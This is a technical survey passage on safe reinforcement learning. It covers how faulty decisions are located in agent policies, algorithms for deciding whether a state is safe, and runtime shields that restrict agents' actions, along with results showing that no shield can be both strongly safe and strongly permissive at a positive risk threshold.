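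They distinguish bugs from faults. A bug is a safe state from which the trained policy is nevertheless unsafe. If a car accelerates into a wall, every earlier state of that drive from which it could have avoided the crash is a bug, including the state 27 steps before, when it turned a corner. Bugs therefore don't show which decision was wrong, but faults do. A fault is a safe state together with the action the policy takes there, when at least one possible outcome of that action is unsafe.

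At threshold zero, the maximally permissive policy allows exactly those actions whose outcomes are all safe states, so a fault is a decision in a safe state that this policy would have forbidden. In the version of the crossings where the agent can't go slow at the second one but can turn back at the first, a policy that goes slow and then fast has its fault at the first crossing, because the agent is no longer in a safe state when it reaches the second. At a positive threshold, a violation can't always be traced to a single decision. An agent that goes fast twice exceeds the threshold of 0.1, but either fast crossing would have been acceptable without the other.

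Their testing method first looks for runs in which the policy fails, steering the simulated outcomes towards states that look close to failure. It then determines which states along each run are safe. Finally, it works backwards through the run to find the faults, reusing its results for states it has already classified.

Jain and colleagues tested neural policies on puzzles, on control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, and on a truck that must not drive off the end of a road. For almost all of the states, they could decide within a fraction of a second whether the state was safe. Their best algorithm, TarjanSafe, found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs, and almost always exactly one. Any run that starts in a safe state and ends in failure contains a fault, so the other failing runs must have started in an unsafe state or been too hard to analyse.

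They also asked whether the policy becomes safe if it may deviate from its usual choices at most once per run. If so, a very small repair is enough. Proving this usually took longer than proving that some safe policy exists, because a policy with unlimited deviations can often stay safe by going round a harmless loop forever, which requires deviating repeatedly.

### Deciding whether a state is safe

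TarjanSafe checks a state by picking an action and examining each possible outcome in the same way. If an outcome is unsafe, the algorithm tries another action. If it returns to a state it is still examining, it treats the loop as safe for the time being, because looping forever without failing counts as safe.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, show that this can take exponential time. Their example is a chain of layers with two states each, where every action can lead to either state of the next layer and the last layer leads back to the start. Nothing in it is dangerous. But TarjanSafe can't confirm that any state is safe until it has settled the whole loop, so it examines the same states again along every path. With 20 layers, the model has 42 states and more than a million paths. (Their theorem gives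 a lower bound of 2ᵐ for m actions. The example gives roughly the square root of that, which is still exponential.)

The graph procedure from the earlier sections works backwards from the failure states and avoids the repetition. Schmalz and Jain's version, Prop-U, ran out of memory on their problems, which have up to 80 variables, because a short description of a failure condition can cover a huge number of states.

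Their own algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and follows it from the state in question. It marks a state as unsafe if every action there can lead to a state already known to be unsafe. It then changes the policy to avoid the marked states and tries again. Each unsuccessful attempt marks at least one new state, so there can't be more attempts than states.

| Algorithm | Time in the best case, if a safe policy exists | Time in the worst case | Result in the experiments |
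|---|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | size of the smallest safe policy | exponential | fast, except on safe states in Flappy Bird |
| Prop-U | number of failure states | number of transitions | out of memory |
| iPI | size of the smallest safe policy | number of transitions × number of states | fast on all tasks |

iPI decided almost all states within a second. On the benchmarks that Jain and colleagues had used, it was about as fast as TarjanSafe. Schmalz and Jain designed a new task, based on the game Flappy Bird, to resemble the chain of layers. A bird flies round a repeating course and must avoid obstacles forever. There, iPI's advantage grew exponentially with the size of the problem. How often real problems have this structure is an open question, since the older benchmarks mostly don't.

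Both fast algorithms check one state at a time, without computing a permissive policy for the whole model. An agent could use them just before taking an action to check that all the action's possible outcomes are safe. Like every method for absolute safety, they require a model that includes every possible outcome.

### Pruning a search tree while the agent acts

An agent that plans while it runs usually has no time to check in advance whether every state is safe. Monte Carlo tree search, a common planning method for such agents, simulates possible futures and stores them in a tree. It records the number of simulations and the average reward for each branch, and explores promising branches more often.

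*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) adds a safety test to this search. Here the agent can't observe its state directly, so it plans with beliefs, which are probability distributions over the states it might be in. Whenever a simulation produces a new belief, the program checks whether the belief satisfies the safety constraint. If it doesn't, the program deletes the action that led there and removes that action's simulations from the counts and averages further up the tree. An action counts as safe only if the constraint also holds later, when the agent continues with safe actions.

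The tree therefore contains only actions that have passed every test so far, and the agent can stop planning at any moment and pick one of them. Methods based on duality, which turn the constraint into a penalty and adjust the penalty's size during the search, are guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only in the limit of infinite planning time, so an agent that has to act after a second has no such guarantee.

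The pruned tree is a permissive policy whose guarantee covers only the futures that the program has simulated. If a planner simulated a fast crossing 20 times, the probability that no run ended in a crash would be about 0.12, and in that case the planner would keep the action as safe. More simulations make this mistake less likely. The graph procedure avoids it by checking every outcome in the model.

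## Shields: permissive policies that restrict a running agent

Unlike a planner that prunes its own search tree, most trained agents have no built-in safety test, and the people who use them may be unable to change them. A shield is a separate component between an agent and its environment that restricts or replaces the agent's actions while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing safety rules in running systems.

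### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it isn't allowed.

A designer who has either kind can construct the other. Let τ(s) be the list that a pre-shield offers in state s, and let c(s, a) be the action that a post-shield carries out when the agent chooses a in s. To get a post-shield from the list, set

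- c(s, a) = a if a is in τ(s)
- c(s, a) = some action in τ(s) otherwise.

In the other direction, τ(s) is the set of actions that the post-shield leaves unchanged, { a : c(s, a) = a }. Heck and colleagues give both conversions for more general shields that also take into account the run so far and the agent's probabilities.

Suppose the pre-shield allows both actions at the first crossing and only slow at the second. The matching post-shield only changes fast to slow at the second crossing. If that crossing had two slow routes, the post-shield could send the agent along either without changing the list of allowed actions. The list therefore determines which actions the shield blocks but not which actions replace them. *Towards Responsible AI* shows that only one correct pre-shield interferes as little as possible, while the post-shields that do so can differ in their replacements.

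The post-shield has the practical advantage of working with a finished agent, even one that has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues give such an agent more control by letting it rank several actions. The shield carries out the highest-ranked safe action and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe.

### Why the guarantee covers any agent

A memoryless pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions that depends only on the current state. If the list is never empty, the shield is a permissive policy, as Heck and colleagues point out for deterministic agents. For a stochastic agent, a shield can be more fine-grained because it can evaluate the agent's whole distribution over actions. For example, it could let the agent go fast with a probability of at most 0.5, which a list of actions cannot express.

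Suppose a verifier has shown that a permissive policy is safe, and a shield enforces it. Whatever the agent proposes, only actions that the permissive policy allows reach the environment. The agent and the shield together therefore behave like a single policy that complies with the permissive one, so their risk is within the threshold.

This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. It applies to a neural network that has barely begun training, one that its developers retrain regularly, and even one whose objective is to crash.

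The shield has to run at every step, use a correct model and receive the true state. If a faulty sensor reports the first crossing when the agent is at the second, the shield will allow the agent to go fast twice.

### The classical shield

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues enforces absolute safety. It requires only a coarse model, called an abstraction, rather than the full MDP. The abstraction must include everything the environment might do, but it needs no probabilities. The construction has four steps.

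1. A program translates the safety requirement into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and enters an error state when the requirement fails.
2. It combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. In each round, the environment picks the next observation and the system picks an action.
3. It computes the states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, using the fixed-point procedure for absolute safety.
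4. In each of these states, the shield allows exactly the actions that lead to another one.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states.

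The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank. The shield also forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain away before the valve may open again. The permitted actions depend on the water level and the time since the valve last moved. The states of the game record both, so the shield is memoryless within the game.

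Alshiekh and colleagues prove two guarantees. *Correctness* means that every run satisfies the requirement and that the agent always has at least one action left. *Minimum interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. To prove the second, they take any blocked action and construct an environment that fits the abstraction and gives every outcome in the abstraction a positive probability. In that environment, the blocked action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. Because the shield is built from the abstraction alone, it has to block the action in case the real environment is this one.

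Both guarantees depend on how accurately the abstraction describes the environment. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 95 litres would be safe, but the shield would still forbid it. An abstraction that omits possible behaviour is more dangerous. If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, such as losing 3 litres in a second through a leak, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. A designer might prefer an emergency stop at that point.

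### Experiments with the classical shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four kinds of task. Each shield for which they report a time took at most 2 seconds to compute.

In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls, staying too long on a bomb or colliding with a moving opponent. Only agents without a shield broke these rules. In the grid with the opponent, the only version of the agent to find the best route was the one that submitted three ranked actions at a time and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

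A simulated car learning to drive round a block without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and was not allowed to surface if it still had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shield prevented every violation without changing the agent's scores. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones found it sooner.

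These tasks are small and their rules are easy to state, so the experiments don't show how hard it is to write a correct abstraction of a more complicated system. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs such an abstraction.

A designer also has to decide how a learning agent is rewarded when the shield replaces its action. The agent can record a penalty for the action it chose, or it can record the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may assign a high value to an unsafe action, because the shield always replaces it with a safe one. Penalties don't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

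### Removing actions from a stochastic agent

A stochastic agent has a distribution over actions, and blocking some of them leaves probabilities that no longer add up to 1. The usual remedy is to rescale. If the shield allows the set τ(s), the agent's new probability for each allowed action a is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s), where the sum runs over all actions b in τ(s).

Blocked actions get probability 0. An agent that simply redraws until the shield accepts an action ends up with the same distribution.

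Suppose an agent chooses between three routes and takes the fast one with probability 0.9, the medium one with 0.02 and the slow one with 0.08. If the shield blocks the fast route and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, they become 0.2 and 0.8. Their ratio stays the same, but the agent now takes the medium route ten times as often as before. A post-shield that always replaces fast with slow would instead give 0.02 for medium and 0.98 for slow. If the agent assigns zero probability to every allowed action, rescaling is impossible, and Heck and colleagues choose uniformly among the safest actions.

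All these outcomes comply with the permissive policy, so its guarantee holds for each, but each is a new stochastic policy whose exact risk needs a new calculation.

If the agent goes fast with probability 0.5 at each crossing, the shield that allows only slow at the second crossing reduces its risk from 0.0975 to 0.05. The agent met the threshold of 0.1 without a shield, but every safe list of allowed actions blocks an action the agent sometimes takes.

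Rescaling can also disturb learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) explains that policy gradient methods normally adjust the policy that produced the actions. With a shield of this kind, π⁺ produces the actions, but the algorithm adjusts π as if π had produced them. The agent may then settle on a poor policy even if the shield has exact information about which actions are safe.

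### Probabilistic logic shields

Yang and colleagues replace the list with a change of probabilities. Their shield has a model that gives each action a probability P(safe | s, a) of being safe in the current state. It multiplies the agent's probabilities by these numbers and rescales:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b.

If every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, this is the same as removing the unsafe ones. Otherwise, the agent still takes risky actions, but less often.

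The safety model consists of logical rules with probabilities attached. In the paper's example, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. A shield that uses a list of allowed actions would first have to treat the obstacle as certain.

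Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one in every state. If X is the safety probability of an action drawn from π, the old policy is safe with probability E[X] and the new one with probability E[X²] / E[X]. The variance of X, E[X²] − E[X]², can't be negative, so E[X²] / E[X] is at least E[X].

However, the improvement can be tiny. At each crossing, going fast is safe with probability 0.9 and going slow with probability 1, so the shield changes the probability of going fast from p to 0.9p / (1 − 0.1p).

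| Probability of going fast, before | After | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.0975 | 0.0925 |
| 0.6 | 0.574 | 0.1164 | 0.1116 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

An agent that always goes fast continues to do so, because multiplying the probability of slow by any factor leaves it at 0. This kind of shield produces another stochastic policy, with no bound that holds for every agent. The proof also concerns safety in the current state as the model defines it, not the risk of the whole run.

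In exchange, the shield works with ordinary policy gradient methods, because its formula is differentiable and gradients can pass through it to the network. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty for the danger that remains. They compared their agent with plain PPO and with an agent behind a shield that rejects unsafe actions, in two versions each of a star-collecting game, a Pac-Man game and a car race. With perfect sensors, their agent committed 50.2% fewer violations during training than PPO and 25.7% fewer than the agent with the rejecting shield. Its returns were slightly higher than those of both. Results with noisy sensors were similar. The comparison favours their method a little, because they chose the penalty weight that gave the fewest violations in each game.

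In the car race, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than using no shield. Its sensors didn't capture the car's inertia, so it allowed actions that carried the car off the track. Looking further ahead would help with such dangers, but it is slow. In Pac-Man, extending the look-ahead from one step to three lowered the normalised violation count from 0.82 to 0.57, but the time to evaluate the safety model rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds, and four steps took 27 seconds.

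### Threshold shields

The classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state, however unlikely, so it is useless where every action carries some risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) instead compare each action with the safest one available.

For every action a in a state, a model checker computes val(a), the smallest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking a. The shield has a parameter δ between 0 and 1 and allows a if

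δ · val(a) ≤ the smallest val(b) over all actions b in that state.

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any action with up to twice the minimum risk, and with δ = 0 it may take any action. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action available.

The rule compares risks by their ratio. The minimum risk is 0 at both crossings, so going fast fails the test for every δ above 0, and the shield forces the agent to go slow twice, as a shield for absolute safety would. If a slow crossing instead fails with probability 0.01 and δ = 0.1, going fast passes the test at the second crossing, because 0.1 × 0.1 ≤ 0.01. It also passes at the first crossing, where going fast and then slow has a risk of 0.109 and the minimum is 0.0199. This small increase in the danger of going slow means that the shield no longer blocks any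 action.

An additive rule avoids this by allowing an action if val(a) exceeds the minimum by no more than a fixed tolerance. In the original example, going fast has val = 0.1 at each crossing, because the calculation assumes the agent will then go slow wherever it can.

| Rule | Allowed at both crossings | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| multiplicative, any δ above 0 | slow | 0 |
| additive, tolerance below 0.1 | slow | 0 |
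| additive, tolerance of 0.1 or more | fast, slow | 0.19 |

Going fast has the same value at both crossings, so the tolerance rule allows it at both or at neither. No single tolerance therefore produces either of the two maximal safe sets.

### Results in Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the multiplicative rule on Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points per dot, loses 1 per step, gains 500 for clearing the maze and loses 500 when a ghost catches it. In the model, the ghosts behave stochastically, with probabilities learned from smaller mazes. The shield looks 10 steps ahead. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

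| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raises the score in every maze. A game ends only when the player wins or a ghost catches it, so the last column also gives the rate of safety violations. A ghost still catches the shielded player in 16% of games in the smallest maze and in practically all games in the largest. In the largest maze, the shield helps the player survive long enough to collect far more dots, but the ghosts eventually surround it, and a look-ahead of 10 steps is too short to prevent this.

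In the second test, a forklift collected packages in a warehouse and had to avoid other forklifts. Jansen and colleagues applied the shield only at the junctions closest to the exit, where traffic was heaviest. With no shielded junctions, the forklift's average score was −186 and it completed 16% of its runs. Shielding two junctions raised these figures to −27.6 and 31%, and shielding eight raised them to 420 and 71%. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

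### What a local test can't bound

The objection to threshold shields is that they judge each action separately, so individually acceptable risks can add up over a run. The naive construction that Tang and colleagues describe has the same flaw. Heck and colleagues conclude that threshold shields don't guarantee any safety.

Jansen and colleagues prove that shielding preserves the minimum risk from every state, since the safest actions always remain available. Some compliant policy is therefore as safe as possible, but not every compliant policy is necessarily safe. They concede that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability.

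They also describe a stricter rule, which assumes the worst later choices instead of the best ones and allows an action only if the resulting risk is within an absolute threshold. With two crossings and a threshold of 0.1, the worst-case risk is 0.1 if the agent goes slow first and 0.19 if it goes fast first. The rule therefore allows only slow at the first crossing and both actions at the second, which is one of the two maximal safe sets. But with three crossings, the worst-case risk is 0.19 even if the agent goes slow first, so the rule blocks every action at the start.

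The argument for the local test is practical. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which dots Pac-Man has already eaten. This reduces the number of states for the classic maze from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². The test for each state is independent of the others, so many tests can run in parallel. Testing the states of the largest maze in the table took about five and a half hours on a single processor core. The results go into a lookup table, and an operator can change δ at any time without recomputing anything, for instance to relax the shield when the agent stops making progress.

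Violations fell in most of the tests, often by a lot. The comparison was with a simple learning agent during its first 300 games, and that agent almost never won without help. The tests therefore show that a threshold shield makes early training much less destructive, not how much it would help an agent that already plays well. This evidence is encouraging for reducing accidents, but the shield's settings can't be used as proof that the risk is at most 0.1.

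### Looking ahead while the agent runs

Even a reduced model can be too large to analyse in advance. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that runs the threshold test while the agent is moving. Many agents have to decide only at certain points. A robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to choose until it reaches the next junction, so the shield can examine the options there before the robot arrives.

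The program builds a small MDP of the near future that includes every way the other agents could move. For each option at the next junction, it computes the smallest probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps and blocks the options that are too risky compared with the safest one. The formal definition averages this probability over all the positions the other agents might reach. An option can therefore be allowed because it is usually safe, even though it would be dangerous if another agent turned left. The program can reduce this problem by repeating the calculation after the other agents have moved.

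The safest action always passes, as in the offline version, but the program compares actions only over the steps it looks ahead. In the version of the crossings where the agent can turn back at the first and must go fast at the second, going slow at the first crossing appears perfectly safe with a one-step look-ahead. At the second crossing, the shield then has to allow going fast, with its risk of 0.1, because no other action is available. A two-step look-ahead would have blocked going slow at the first crossing. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points, which makes such traps less likely but can't rule out those that take more steps to appear.

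The calculation also has no time limit, so the method is suitable only if the agent can wait safely until the shield has finished. It probably won't work if the agent has to decide at every step.

Könighofer and colleagues used a two-player version of the game Snake to test whether agents trained behind a shield learn to be safe themselves. Some shields only blocked actions, while others also gave the agent a negative reward for each blocked action. Shielded agents performed better during training in every case, but in most of the experiments their final policies were less safe than those of agents that had trained without a shield and learned from their accidents. Penalizing blocked actions didn't solve the problem. These results agree with the warning by Alshiekh and colleagues that the shield has to stay on.

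### Shields based on permissibility

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, build shields without a model of the environment. They call an action non-permissible if it can't lead to the best possible result, a notion that earlier work used to speed up learning. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to permissive policies. They assume that every unsafe action ends the run with the lowest possible reward, so unsafe actions are never optimal and a single list can cover both unsafe and pointless actions.

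The user writes the list by hand and may leave gaps in it. For CartPole, a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole, the only kind of mistake listed is pushing the cart away from the side to which the pole is falling, once the pole leans by more than 3 degrees. The shield replaces this push with the opposite one. The agent is supposed to learn from experience what to do in situations the list doesn't cover.

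The shielded agent mastered CartPole in 200 runs, while the same learning algorithm without a shield had not mastered it after 500. The shielded agent needed 40 runs for a lane-keeping task and 1,550 for the game Flappy Bird, which took 1,750 without a shield. Politowicz and colleagues also report better final performance than with a classical shield, but the comparison depends on how they set up the classical shield. For CartPole, its safety requirement covered only the angle of the pole, although a run also fails if the cart moves too far to the side. When the classical shield replaced an action, they credited the reward to the action the agent had originally chosen, which is one of two options that Alshiekh and colleagues describe.

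The method guarantees that the agent never carries out an action on the list. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still reach a state from which failure is inevitable, like a driver who turns too late to overcome the car's momentum. The classical shield avoids such states by computing them in advance, although Politowicz and colleagues present the problem as a limit of shields in general. That computation requires a model, which their method does not use.

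They also restrict the method to environments without randomness. At the two crossings, going fast succeeds nine times out of ten, so it can be both dangerous and optimal if the reward for speed is high enough. The assumption that unsafe actions are never optimal then fails, and a shield has to account for the probability of an accident.

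## Why no shield for a positive threshold is both safe and least restrictive

At threshold zero, the classical shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. When the threshold is positive, so that some risk is acceptable, the threshold shields of Jansen and colleagues guarantee neither property. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can guarantee both in every MDP, even if it can use the full history of the run and the probability with which the agent chooses each action.

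### Strong safety and strong permissiveness

In their framework, the agent proposes a probability distribution over actions at each step. The shield receives this proposal and the history, which consists of the states so far, the actions taken and the distributions those actions were drawn from. It either leaves the proposal unchanged or keeps only the minimum-risk actions and rescales their probabilities.

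Such a shield can limit the agent's probabilities, and the limit can depend on everything that has happened in the run.

A shield is *strongly safe* if it keeps the risk within the threshold whatever policy the agent follows. It is *strongly permissive* if it never changes the choices of an agent whose policy is already safe. At threshold zero, these are the guarantees that Alshiekh and colleagues call correctness and minimum interference.

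### The impossibility proof

The counterexample has five states: a start, a left room, a right room, a bad state and a goal. The start leads to each room with probability 0.5. In either room, the agent can take a risky action, which always leads to the bad state, or a safe one, which always leads to the goal. The threshold is 0.5.

| Agent | In the left room | In the right room | Risk | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
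| A | risky | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| B | safe | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| C | risky | risky | 1 | no |

A strongly permissive shield has to let A take the risky action in the left room and B take it in the right room. When C enters the left room, its history and proposal are the same as A's, so the shield has to let C take the risky action too. In the right room, C's history and proposal are the same as B's, so the shield has to allow the risky action there as well. The shield therefore never changes C's choices, and C's risk is 1, so a strongly permissive shield can't be strongly safe in this MDP.

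Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 by letting some runs bypass the rooms. For a threshold of 0.1, for example, a run could enter each room with probability 0.05, go straight to the bad state with probability 0.05, and go straight to the goal otherwise. The total risk is then exactly 0.1 if one room is risky and 0.15 if two are.

The same problem occurs at the two crossings if agents can randomise. For example, three agents might all go fast at the first crossing with probability 0.5.

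| At the second crossing, after going fast | At the second crossing, after going slow | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| fast | slow | 0.095 |
| slow | fast | 0.1 |
| fast | fast | 0.145 |

The agents in the top two rows are safe at the threshold of 0.1, so a strongly permissive shield has to allow both. The agent in the bottom row is unsafe, but on every run it makes the same choices as one of those two, so the shield has to allow it as well. The rule that allows at most one fast crossing avoids this conflict only because it blocks some safe stochastic agents.

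### Why one run is not enough

A policy's risk depends on all the runs it could produce, but a shield observes only the current run. In the left room, the risky action is acceptable if the agent would have been careful in the right room, and the shield cannot determine that from the history.

Heck and colleagues express this through a general property of shields. If a shield allows every policy in a set, it must also allow any policy that, along each finite history, makes the same choices as some member of the set, even if that member differs between histories. At threshold zero, the set of safe policies already includes all such combinations, because a policy with any risk must take a dangerous action on some run, and no safe policy would take it there. At a positive threshold, safe policies can combine into an unsafe one, as A and B combine into C.

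The theorem therefore depends on the shield not knowing the agent's complete policy. A component that knew it could build the induced Markov chain in advance, compute the risk, and then allow every action the agent chooses if the policy is safe, or only minimum-risk actions if it isn't. But designers use shields largely because shields work with agents whose policies are unknown or still changing.

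### The optimistic shield

One way to handle the missing information is to assume that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible on every other branch. Heck and colleagues call the result the optimistic shield. It keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken on the current run:

extra risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Qmin(sₖ, dₖ) − Vmin(sₖ)), where the sum runs over all steps k up to and including the current proposal.

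Here sₖ is the state at step k, and Vmin(sₖ) is the minimum risk from it. Qmin(sₖ, dₖ) is the risk if the agent draws its action from the distribution dₖ and then behaves as safely as possible. Pr(hₖ) is the probability of the path up to step k, given the distributions the agent has used. The shield allows a proposal if the total stays at or below λ − Vmin(s₀), where λ is the threshold and s₀ is the initial state.

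At the two crossings, the minimum risk is 0, so the budget is 0.1. An agent that goes fast at the first crossing uses all of it. Going fast again would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield makes the agent go slow. An agent that starts slow can still go fast at the second crossing. The shield therefore allows a deterministic agent at most one fast crossing, so the agent's risk never exceeds 0.1.

It fails for the agent that goes fast with probability 0.5 at the first crossing and always goes fast at the second.

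| Choice | Probability of getting there | Extra risk of the choice | Amount added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| first crossing: fast with probability 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| second crossing, after going fast: fast | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| second crossing, after going slow: fast | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The three amounts add up to 0.145, which is the agent's true risk. But no single run includes both of the bottom rows, so the shield's total is either 0.095 or 0.1, and the shield never blocks anything.

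The table also shows why the optimistic shield is strongly permissive. A policy's risk above the minimum is made up of such amounts from all branches, and none is negative. The shield adds only the amounts on the current run, so its total can't exceed the policy's actual extra risk. A safe policy therefore never exceeds the budget.

With many branches, the shield may give no protection. Suppose the agent enters one of 100 rooms with equal probability, each room has the same two actions as before, and the threshold is 0.01. Taking the risky action in any one room adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to the total risk, which does not exceed the threshold. The shield therefore allows the risky action in every room, and an agent that always takes it has a risk of 1.

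### The pessimistic shield

The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much danger the agent has already avoided:

avoided risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Vmax(sₖ) − Qmax(sₖ, dₖ)).

Vmax and Qmax are defined like Vmin and Qmin, but for the most dangerous later behaviour instead of the safest. The shield passes a proposal only if the total is at least Vmax(s₀) − λ. Until then, it restricts the agent to minimum-risk actions.

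The maximum risk at the crossings is 0.19 and the threshold is 0.1, so the agent first has to avoid a risk of 0.09. Going slow at the first crossing lowers the maximum to 0.1, and the agent may then take any action. Going fast there avoids none of this risk, so the shield replaces it with going slow.

| Agent's policy | Its own risk | With the optimistic shield | With the pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
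| slow-slow | 0 | unchanged, risk 0 | unchanged, risk 0 |
| fast-slow | 0.1 | unchanged, risk 0.1 | slow-slow, risk 0 |
| slow-fast | 0.1 | unchanged, risk 0.1 | unchanged, risk 0.1 |
| fast-fast | 0.19 | fast-slow, risk 0.1 | slow-fast, risk 0.1 |
| fast with probability 0.5 at each | 0.0975 | unchanged, risk 0.0975 | slow, then fast with probability 0.5, risk 0.05 |
| fast with probability 0.5, then always fast | 0.145 | unchanged, risk 0.145 | slow-fast, risk 0.1 |

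The pessimistic shield is strongly safe, but it needlessly changes fast-slow and the half-and-half agent. It becomes stricter with more crossings. At the same threshold, an agent with twenty crossings can go fast only at the last one. In the example with two rooms, the shield never allows a risky action, because avoiding the danger in one room gives no information about the other.

Heck and colleagues compare the shields on an example that amounts to three crossings in a row, where the agent must go fast at the third. The minimum risk is then 0.1, the maximum is 0.271, and the threshold is 0.2. The agent proposes to go fast at the first crossing with probability 0.5. The optimistic shield allows this because it adds 0.045 to the minimum risk, which is within the shield's budget of 0.1. The pessimistic shield blocks it because it lowers the maximum risk by only 0.0405, and the shield requires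 a reduction of 0.071.

### Weak guarantees

Each of these shields guarantees either safety or permissiveness, and a weaker version of the other. The optimistic shield is *weakly safe*: at every point of a run, some safe policy would have made all the same choices so far. The pessimistic shield is *weakly permissive*: it changes a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices up to and including that one. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to "innocent until proven guilty" and the pessimistic shield to the reverse.

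Weak safety is of little use as a guarantee, as the example with 100 rooms shows, but a threshold shield does not provide even that. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any threshold and any setting δ strictly between 0 and 1, the multiplicative rule of Jansen and colleagues can break both weak guarantees. With a single crossing and a threshold of 0.1, no policy is unsafe, yet the rule forbids going fast. If instead the safest action has a risk of 0.1 and another has a risk of 0.14, the rule with δ = 0.5 allows both, although the second exceeds the threshold.

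At threshold zero, the optimistic and pessimistic shields are identical to the classical one.

### Saturated shields

A designer who insists on strong safety can still ask for a shield that restricts no more than necessary. Heck and colleagues call a strongly safe shield *saturated* if no other strongly safe shield passes all the same policies and at least one more. Saturation compares two shields only when one passes every policy that the other does, whereas the penalties of Dräger and colleagues rank all permissive policies by a single score.

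The two-room example has infinitely many saturated shields. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can limit the probability of the risky action to p in the left room and 1 − p in the right one. The highest risk is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, which equals the threshold. Each value of p gives a different shield, and none passes everything that another passes.

A similar choice arises at the crossings. After an agent has gone fast with probability 0.5 at the first crossing, one shield might let it go fast at the second only if it went slow at the first. Another might let it go fast at the second with probability up to about 0.526, whatever it did at the first. Both shields keep the risk at 0.1, but only the second allows an agent to go fast with probability 0.5 at each crossing regardless of what it did before.

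Every MDP has a saturated shield as long as some policy is safe. To prove this, Heck and colleagues take a growing sequence of safe shields and combine them into one that passes everything any of them passes. If the combined shield let an unsafe policy through, that policy would already exceed the threshold within some finite number of steps. Only finitely many histories are possible in that time, so a single shield far enough along the sequence would already allow all the choices involved and would itself be unsafe. The combined shield is therefore safe, and Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for infinite sets, gives a largest element. (This argument works for avoiding bad states but not for reaching a goal, as the waiting example shows.)

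Every saturated shield passes all the policies that the pessimistic shield passes and none that the optimistic shield blocks. Heck and colleagues conjecture that the pessimistic shield passes exactly the policies that all saturated shields pass.

### Building a shield from observed choices

The proof that saturated shields exist doesn't show how to find one or give a reason to prefer one over another. Heck and colleagues choose one based on the agent's behaviour. Their *offline* construction starts with a log of the agent's past choices, each paired with the history in which the agent made it.

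1. The shield initially passes only minimum-risk actions.
2. The program takes the next choice from the log and adds it to what the shield allows, together with the earlier choices that led to it.
3. It computes the highest risk over all agents behind the enlarged shield. If this is within the threshold, the addition stays. Otherwise, the program undoes it.
4. It repeats this for the rest of the log.

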